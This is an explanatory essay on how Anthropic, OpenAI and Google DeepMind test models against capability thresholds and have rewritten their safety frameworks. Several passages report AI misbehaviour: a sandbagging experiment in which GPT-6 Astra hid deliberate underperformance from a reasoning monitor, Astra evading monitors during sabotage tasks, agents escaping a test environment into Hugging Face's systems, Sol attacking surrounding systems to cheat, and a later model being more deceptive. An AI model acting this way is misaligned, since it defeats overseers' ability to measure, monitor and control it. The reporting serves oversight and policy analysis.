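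A high score alone isn't enough to decide that a model has crossed the threshold, because the framework also calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Unlike the measurement of an insured unemployment rate, this one ends with a judgment by the company's own officials.

Under Anthropic's policy in early 2025, a model crossed the company's best-known threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Staff tested the model and wrote a report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether it had crossed the threshold. A model that had crossed it needed the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which protect against misuse and theft of the model.

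Google DeepMind tested its own models against an "alert threshold", set below the full capability threshold to give it time to prepare. Under the early 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model crossed one full threshold if it could cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. Internal councils reviewed the response plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in spring 2025. Google DeepMind judged that the model was still below the full threshold, and responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

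At all three companies, the advisers, the decision-makers and most of the testers work for the developer. Outsiders supply some of the evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations would examine its models and safeguards on site.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

An easy test can show that a model is below a capability threshold, but not that the model has crossed it. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon out of one, but a model that answers them all correctly may still be of little use to a beginner who keeps contaminating the samples.

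Some made-up numbers show how lopsided this is. Suppose we think beforehand that a model has a 20% chance of being above the threshold. A model above it passes the test 95% of the time, and a model below it passes 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is above the threshold is

$$P(\text{above}\mid\text{fail})=\frac{0.2\times0.05}{0.2\times0.05+0.8\times0.4}\approx3\%$$

if it fails the test, and

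$$P(\text{above}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.2\times0.95}{0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.6}\approx28\%$$

if it passes. Failing nearly clears the model, while passing leaves us not far from where we started. And as models improve, more of the harmless ones pass too. Once they also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the probability at exactly 20%, and the test has become useless.

By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly and easily. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to argue that it was high. The company called this gap a "zone of ambiguity" and admitted that its preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected.

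Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial to test whether a model's help gets people further with practical work in a real laboratory, which a written test can't show. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models have been released by the time they finish.

A late result can still confirm a danger, because if an old model gave beginners a lot of help, its more capable successor probably could too. But the successor might give a lot of help even if the old model gave little, so a company can hardly ever use a slow trial to show that the model it currently sells is safe.

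With a gap this wide, the company's default when it doesn't know whether a model has crossed the threshold matters a great deal. If the company requires safeguards unless someone can show that the model is below the threshold, every model in the ambiguous range gets them, whereas none does if it requires them only once someone has shown that the model is above it. The original test for Trade Adjustment Assistance put the burden of proof on applicants, and nobody qualified for seven years.

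When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. It found that this solved only part of its problem, because it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, and "we can't rule it out" is a weak argument for action.

### Scores that come out too low

The calculation above assumes that a test score reflects what the model can do, but the score can be too low if testers phrase the task badly, give the model too few tools or stop too early. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model could do in the real world.

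A test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much the time allowed can affect the result. Experts had the model try to break into a web browser, using up to 64 subagents (helper copies working on parts of the task). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it first succeeded after 29 hours, so a test stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

Safety training can also hide an ability. If a model refuses to answer a question about dangerous biology, a simple grader marks the refusal wrong, although the model may well be able to answer correctly. OpenAI corrects for this by counting refusals as correct answers, which gives an upper bound on the model's score. The table shows how this changed Astra's scores on the four tests OpenAI uses for its High threshold in biology.

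| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two of four tests on its uncorrected scores. It passed three after the correction for refusals, which raised its practical knowledge score from well below the threshold to well above it. The rule for counting refusals can affect whether the trigger fires, as the rule for counting people on extended benefits did in 1981, but OpenAI chose the version that makes it more likely to fire.

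A harder problem would arise if a model did badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their scores from 84.8% to 68.9%. It then told them to hide what they were doing. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

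Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, so the experiment doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. But a model that can recognize a test could in principle behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, and OpenAI lists test awareness among the limits of its findings on Astra's behavior. A model might therefore be able to affect its own test results, a problem that doesn't arise when a trigger depends on a state's unemployment rate.

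Scores can also be too high. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently.

A company has more reason to recheck a test score that is too high than one that is too low, because the high score could trigger an expensive delay, while the low score lets the launch go ahead.

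### The first thresholds that companies treated as crossed

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was over the weapons threshold, as it could with earlier models, though it had not established that the model was over it. The safeguards proved feasible at what Anthropic later called a reasonable cost.

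OpenAI took a similar approach. In June 2025 it described how it was preparing for models that would reach its High threshold in biology. The next month, as a precaution and without firm proof, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that by December the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High cybersecurity risk. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

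A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the threshold from drifting. If the comparison were with today's tools, a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, could become very dangerous without any of them crossing the threshold. The look-back rule for extended unemployment benefits has this flaw, since a state whose unemployment stays high eventually stops qualifying.

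Astra, too, is rated High in biology. OpenAI called this rating precautionary because two of the three tests that Astra passed may now be too easy to distinguish between strong models, and laboratory studies could still change the conclusion. Astra scored below every threshold on four other tests, which are meant to detect the Critical level. OpenAI set those thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, but called them preliminary, so it was still deciding what counts as Critical when it tested Astra.

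### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the designation formal on September 1. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in any area.

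The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's own security experts, who set Astra to attack widely used, hardened software and were not allowed to give it any ideas. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but that browser lacked some of the usual protections, so the experts had it try again on the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's permissions. It used previously unknown flaws in both the browser and the operating system.

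Irregular, an outside security laboratory, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI interpreted its threshold in a way that made the trigger fire, though the wording left room to decide otherwise. The threshold requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and the two successes that OpenAI described in most detail were against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have called that result a near miss and asked for more tests. By contrast, the Labor Department started reading the words "contributed importantly" more strictly in 1981, and approvals of trade aid collapsed.

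### What OpenAI paused

The response to Astra overlapped with the aftermath of an accident earlier in the summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not one of those agents. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, which is a normal way to measure a model's full capabilities. The accident shows that thorough capability evaluations can be dangerous, which gives companies a reason to make them less thorough.

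Over the following weeks, OpenAI stopped several kinds of work. Much of it was reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

| Work that stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| Work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements | From August 7, until each piece of work met them |
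| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on September 1 |

It is hard to say how much of this the threshold caused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) gave both the accident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, the company wrote that it had paused training after the accident to harden its systems, and didn't mention the threshold in that sentence. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and that the company denied its new safeguards were a direct reaction to Hugging Face.

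Some effects clearly did come from the threshold. On August 7, the day of the announcement, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools. It had previously required this only for training and testing. It also stopped the work with Astra that didn't meet the new security rules. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

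Whether OpenAI did everything its framework required is less clear. Fortune described the framework as a commitment to pause development at the Critical level. The text requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra and continued the work that met its new controls.

This may well have complied with the text, which requires a halt only until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI decides what that standard is. OpenAI listed its stricter controls in the same announcement that said it could not rule out the Critical level, so on a literal reading the halt could have ended the day it began. A separate passage requires the safeguards to work during development, but it lets OpenAI judge whether they are good enough.

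### The grounds for release

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after the formal designation. The Safety Advisory Group had made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership had decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The safeguards had to cover both the risk that criminals would use Astra to attack important systems and the risk that Astra would attack them without being asked.

OpenAI addressed the first by training the model to refuse more reliably. On a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. Other protections, such as filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* pointed out that this also withholds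 those abilities from some of the businesses and agencies that want to find and fix their own weaknesses.

OpenAI built a test for the second danger, based on the Hugging Face accident. It gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A week after the launch, OpenAI warned in its system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

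The caution was justified, because other tests had found that Astra is harder to supervise than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to carry out sabotage. In one experiment, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning led it to write less, and the monitor missed more attacks. In the same experiment, a second monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every successful attack.

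The test results were mixed, showing that the model behaved better than its predecessor but was also better at hiding bad behavior. OpenAI weighed these findings and decided to release it, but an outsider could not have determined from the framework beforehand whether it should. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard even harder to quantify than the threshold.

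Doubt about whether the model had crossed the threshold led OpenAI to tighten its controls before the formal designation. If it had waited for the designation, it would have started 25 days later and had two days to do the work.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI reorganized the staff who measure its models' capabilities. The first version of its framework, from 2023, gave the technical work to a dedicated Preparedness team. As thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* described it at the time, the team tests, the advisory group recommends, the leadership decides and the board can overrule the leadership.

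On August 17, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face accident. The newspaper said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Articles in other outlets repeated the report, including *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026).

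OpenAI denied the Financial Times story, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

Both accounts describe senior people in charge of separate subjects, and Constantin notes that nobody disputes this. They differ over whether people who work this way still form a team. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had the whole picture, but OpenAI's reply at least names one person who should have it.

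The reorganization evidently didn't stop the trigger from firing, since OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra roughly a week after the reported change. It might matter more in a borderline case. Testers on a separate team have a boss whose main job is to find problems, but testers inside a larger team may depend for promotion on a manager who also has a product to ship. Neither account establishes who the testers now report to day to day, below the head of safety.

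### Firing against the company's interest

Anthropic and OpenAI have both fired triggers they control more than once, on evidence that they could have argued away. In the Astra case, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

But in several ways this was an easy case. The delay was short, for one thing. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. In the simple model of false alarms and misses, it is worth acting when the probability of danger exceeds $F/(F+M)$, where $F$ is the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the cost of a miss. Suppose that a miss would cost the company itself as much as 20 weeks of delay. If the safeguards take four weeks, the company gains from firing when the probability of danger is above

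$$\frac{4}{4+20}\approx17\%.$$

If they take a year, the figure is

$$\frac{52}{52+20}\approx72\%.$$

Given the same evidence of a 50% risk, the same company would fire the trigger in the first case and look for reasons not to in the second. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a company's willingness to accept a month's delay is weak evidence that it would accept a year's.

The Hugging Face accident had also changed what OpenAI stood to lose. A model that can break out of a test environment threatens its developer first, and the framework names OpenAI's own infrastructure as a possible target of a Critical model. Outsiders would normally bear much of the harm from a missed danger, but in this case OpenAI would have borne a large share of it, while reporters and governments were already watching the company. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*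 quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had volunteered its plans for a delay.

OpenAI may even have gained from the announcement. A company that says its model is too capable to release without extra protection looks careful, and also tells customers that the model is very good. The designation could still be sincere, and the evidence for it was strong, but announcing it was easier for OpenAI than admitting a defect would have been.

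A policy would be harder to follow if a threshold required safeguards that nobody knows how to build. Partly because of that prospect, Anthropic rewrote its policy before any model reached the policy's higher safety levels. One of those levels might have required security against the most capable state-backed hackers, which a report by the research organization RAND described as "currently not possible". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached the Critical thresholds.

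OpenAI has also stopped work for safety reasons without using a capability threshold. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped using its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet immediately after the Hugging Face accident. The company was responding to an event that had already happened, so nobody had to estimate what a model might be able to do.

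## How AI companies have rewritten their thresholds

A company that finds a capability threshold inconvenient can change the threshold instead of disputing test scores. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all rewritten their frameworks. Some of these revisions fixed real faults, and at least one made a threshold easier to reach.

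### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of its policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each a set of safeguards for models up to a certain level of danger. It promised to pause training or delay a release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards for the next level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

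| Clause | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause or delay whenever safeguards fall behind | No training or release of catastrophically dangerous models unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Delay in two scenarios, both of which depend on competitors |
| Careless competitors | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | A reason to loosen safeguards | The reason the strictest safeguards are only recommendations |
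| Next safety level | Define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models | Promise dropped in March 2025 | No numbered levels for future models |
| Evidence | Set tests, such as 50% success on a list of autonomy tasks | An argument that the model is far enough below the threshold | Regular reports on the overall risk |

In Anthropic's policy, the clause about competitors changed most. Anthropic stated in a 2023 footnote that other companies' dangerous language models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. According to GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, the only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that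 case it would also press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reversed the default. The safeguards that Anthropic thinks the most dangerous models need are now recommendations for the whole industry, and the company promises to delay its own work for them in only two scenarios:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
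- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither applies if several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. Both also require good evidence about rivals' unreleased models, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack.

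### Safety levels that nobody defined

In 2023 Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to specify its tests before training any model that reached ASL-3. It dropped that promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels. Two months later it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included thresholds above ASL-3. One was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected this threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it planned to describe in a future update, but the next update abolished them.

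Part of Anthropic's trigger had a threshold but no specified response. The company said in February 2026 that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That is a fair point, but it also means the company had been promising since 2023 to meet a standard it had never written down.

### One threshold, several definitions

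Anthropic has repeatedly redefined its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model crossed the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to the lower threshold. On February 10, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the lower threshold in version 3.0 of its policy. The remaining threshold applied to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

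In April Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity, since doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

Anthropic changed the definition again in July. The threshold is now met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. For the second route, let $r$ be the current rate of progress, $b$ the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and $f$ the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. The test is

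$$r \ge 2\max(b, f),$$

and the trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

Comparing $r$ with $f$ as well as $b$ can change whether the threshold is met. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to half its old pace, and AI has restored it to the old pace. Then $f=1$, $b=0.5$ and $r=1$. AI has doubled the rate of progress, but the threshold isn't met, because $r$ would have to be 2. Anthropic makes both comparisons because AI might only keep offsetting the slowdown, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

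The new definition took effect on July 8, and within months outsiders were asking whether Anthropic had met it by July 15, the date its next risk report covered. Anthropic gave a private version of the report to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low at that date, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had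 not worked on the assessment or seen the private data.

Four days after Cotra's post, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, according to a company document dated the day before. The words "observe or expect" in the July text made this possible. If the threshold had applied only to finished models, the trigger probably would not have fired yet, so the revision seems to have made it fire earlier.

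### The reports and the roadmap

Version 3.0 also added two obligations. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals against which it grades itself. The report must cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must approve the report.

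Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for finding holes in its biological weapons filters on October 6, almost three months ahead of target. Anthropic had only moderate confidence of reaching this goal when it set it, so the target was not obviously easy. But missing a roadmap goal causes Anthropic some embarrassment, whereas missing an ASL safeguard was supposed to stop a launch.

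In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed what it had to leave out. This is better than a company assessing itself in private, but other researchers can't check METR's reading of the data.

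Changes since then have tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. In May it rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model must now be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, which sounds harder to meet than the old wording about significant help. But the weapon now need only threaten damage comparable to Covid-19, whereas the old text required far more. In July the company stopped promising the full risk reports to all regular staff and instead guaranteed them to at least 200 employees.

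### OpenAI's two frameworks

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated each model's danger as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. It allowed OpenAI to release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower. If that rating was critical, it forbade further development except work to make the model safer.

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped rating the risk that remains after safeguards and kept only the High and Critical levels. A Critical model now needs safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient. The company has to judge how well its safeguards work under both versions of the policy, but the 2023 version also made it rate the remaining risk on a scale with a fixed limit.

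OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks. In 2023 a model would have been rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The company now handles persuasion risks through its rules for users and for model behavior, which have no threshold that would stop development or release.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework added a clause under which OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are stricter than those Anthropic set in 2024, mainly because they require OpenAI to disclose the adjustment.

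OpenAI began another rewrite in August 2026, after the Hugging Face accident. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it said it had introduced safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. Reviews at each step could catch problems that a pre-launch test would find too late. Whether they constrain OpenAI more than a fixed limit depends on how often reviewers reject a model.

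### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind made a similar change a year before Anthropic did in 2026. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, described pausing development or deployment, or adding other precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

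In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. Both companies presumably had access to much the same research, so their different decisions suggest that there is little settled science on which risks to track.

### Applying the old rules to 2026 models

A replay test is less precise for AI companies' thresholds than for unemployment rates, because someone has to guess how the company would have judged each model. It can still show where a revision changed the required response.

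| Situation in 2026 | Earlier text | Text in force |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic trains models beyond ASL-3 | 2023: define the tests for ASL-4 first | No such requirement |
| Anthropic declares that AI is dramatically speeding up its research | 2025: at least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Security research, closer monitoring, alignment tests and reports with outside review |
| OpenAI continues to develop GPT-6 Astra | 2023: only if safeguards have reduced the danger to high | Only after specifying safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
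| OpenAI releases Astra | 2023: only if safeguards have reduced the danger to medium | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |

The requirement in the first row might have been easy for Anthropic to meet, since it could have complied by writing a document. Anthropic also promised in the 2023 policy not to deploy ASL-3 models until thorough attempts to misuse them found "no risk of catastrophe", which would have been harder to satisfy. Taken literally, that promise would probably have blocked every leading model of 2026, including many that have done no known catastrophic harm.

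The second row shows a bigger loss. Version 1.0 had no threshold for AI research, so the comparison starts from the 2025 text. That text required security that could stop state-level thieves, and Anthropic expected that it might need even stronger security. Anthropic also expected to have to argue that it had reduced the risk of models pursuing their own goals to an acceptable level. The strict security standard is now a recommendation to the industry.

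The 2025 threshold concerned what a model could do, and Anthropic based its November decision on models it hadn't built yet. The old trigger might therefore have fired some months later, but it would have required much more of Anthropic.

The old limits would have mattered more for Astra's release than for its development. In August, OpenAI could have argued that its new controls had reduced the danger from critical to high. To release the model in September, it would have had to claim a reduction of two levels, to medium. That would have been a bold claim, even with further protections in place, because the model still fell for some attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI might have made the claim anyway, or released Astra only to selected users for longer.

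### The case for rewriting

Early thresholds were guesses, and some were bad ones. The 2023 policy treated early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for ASL-3 safeguards. A year later Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, didn't justify them, and downgraded the threshold to a prompt for further testing. It also doubled the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter one had rushed its testers. (The company had just finished a round three days late, so it was also relaxing a rule that it had broken.)

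The second argument is that a company that pauses alone may not make the world safer. Suppose that Anthropic's models have a probability $q$ of causing a catastrophe and everyone else's have a probability $r$, independently. If Anthropic carries on, the total risk is

$$1-(1-q)(1-r) = r + q(1-r).$$

If it pauses, its own share disappears, but the risk from the others may change by some amount $d$. Pausing reduces the total risk only if

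$$d < q(1-r).$$

With $q$ at 2% and $r$ at 10%, the limit is 1.8 percentage points. Anthropic expects $d$ to be positive because, if it paused, careless developers would set the pace and it would lose its influence on safety research. GovAI points to an effect that would make $d$ negative. A pause by a leading company would credibly signal that it took the danger seriously, and might push governments and competitors to act. Nobody has good estimates of either effect. A company would hardly lose its place in the field over six weeks, so the argument against pausing alone is much stronger for a year-long pause than for a short one.

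Anthropic has made a similar argument in public. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported in June that the company wanted leading laboratories to agree on a temporary pause or slowdown. According to a summary published by Fudan University, Anthropic thought a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less.

The third argument is that staff have a strong reason not to admit a threshold has been crossed if doing so may stop the company for a year. Karnofsky reported feeling that pressure inside Anthropic. Events since then fit the argument fairly well. In February the company removed the most expensive consequences of its AI research threshold, and in November it declared the threshold met, on evidence it could easily have called inconclusive. But February's change may not be the reason, because Anthropic made the declaration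 in a stock-market filing, where leaving out important facts can bring lawsuits.

### The case that this is disarmament

The November declaration also supports the critics. A threshold that a company can declare crossed with little consequence resembles the Medicare funding warning, which officials issue on schedule and Congress ignores. Anthropic's response is more substantial, but the company had launched its ambitious security projects by April and finished the system for testing its filters in October, so part of what the trigger was supposed to bring about had happened before it fired. Crossing the threshold therefore forced Anthropic to do little, though supporters can reasonably call the earlier work good preparation.

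Anthropic's argument that the old requirements were impossible is also weaker than it looks, because the RAND judgment Anthropic quoted was about SL5, the highest security standard. The 2025 policy required only ASL-4 security as a minimum, which GovAI equates with SL4, one level lower. SL4 might still have been ruinously expensive for a company acting alone, but that is different from being impossible.

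The timing is also suspicious. Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 two months before it first needed ASL-3. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop, and activated ASL-3 later the same month. It abolished the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after admitting that the threshold was hard to rule out. An innocent explanation is that people discover what is wrong with a rule when they have to apply it. And with eight revisions in under three years, some were bound to fall near important dates. But a company that rewrites its rules only when they are about to apply will tend to find faults in the ones that would restrict it.

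GovAI's researchers had mixed views of Anthropic's new policy. They first reacted badly to the company dropping its commitment to pause, which they thought made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They warmed to the policy after comparing three options: Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it but use the exception that applied when competitors were careless, or drop it openly. Using the exception would have rewarded the company for arguing that its models added little to the danger, even when they added a lot. The researchers preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly, partly because they had never thought it was likely to pause.

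If a promise was never credible, withdrawing it loses little, but the public had relied on this one for more than two years. GovAI itself notes that many people thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them. It also suggests binding promises that Anthropic could have kept even in a competitive market, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability.

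Revising the policy was more honest than quietly ignoring the old text would have been, but it also disarmed the trigger, in the sense used for the other triggers. The most demanding part of the original response no longer followed, even though Anthropic declared that the condition had occurred.

### Stopping without a trigger

Since September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back work even though no capability threshold required it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping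 to the tasks it was allowed to do. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

On November 30 Anthropic announced that it would delay training of its next model by at least six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei saying the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Twenty days earlier, the company had declared that its AI research threshold had been met, but its policy did not call for a delay. Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as voluntary steps toward rules he wants for the whole industry.

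Decisions based on judgment can address dangers that a threshold misses. The reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behavior, which a capability threshold could have missed because a model can be deceptive without being better at hacking than its predecessor. At Anthropic, judgment also has a better record of stopping work than the old promise to pause, which never led to a pause in the two and a half years it was in force.

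But the stops so far have caused little loss or delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news, so investors evidently didn't expect it to lose much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely.

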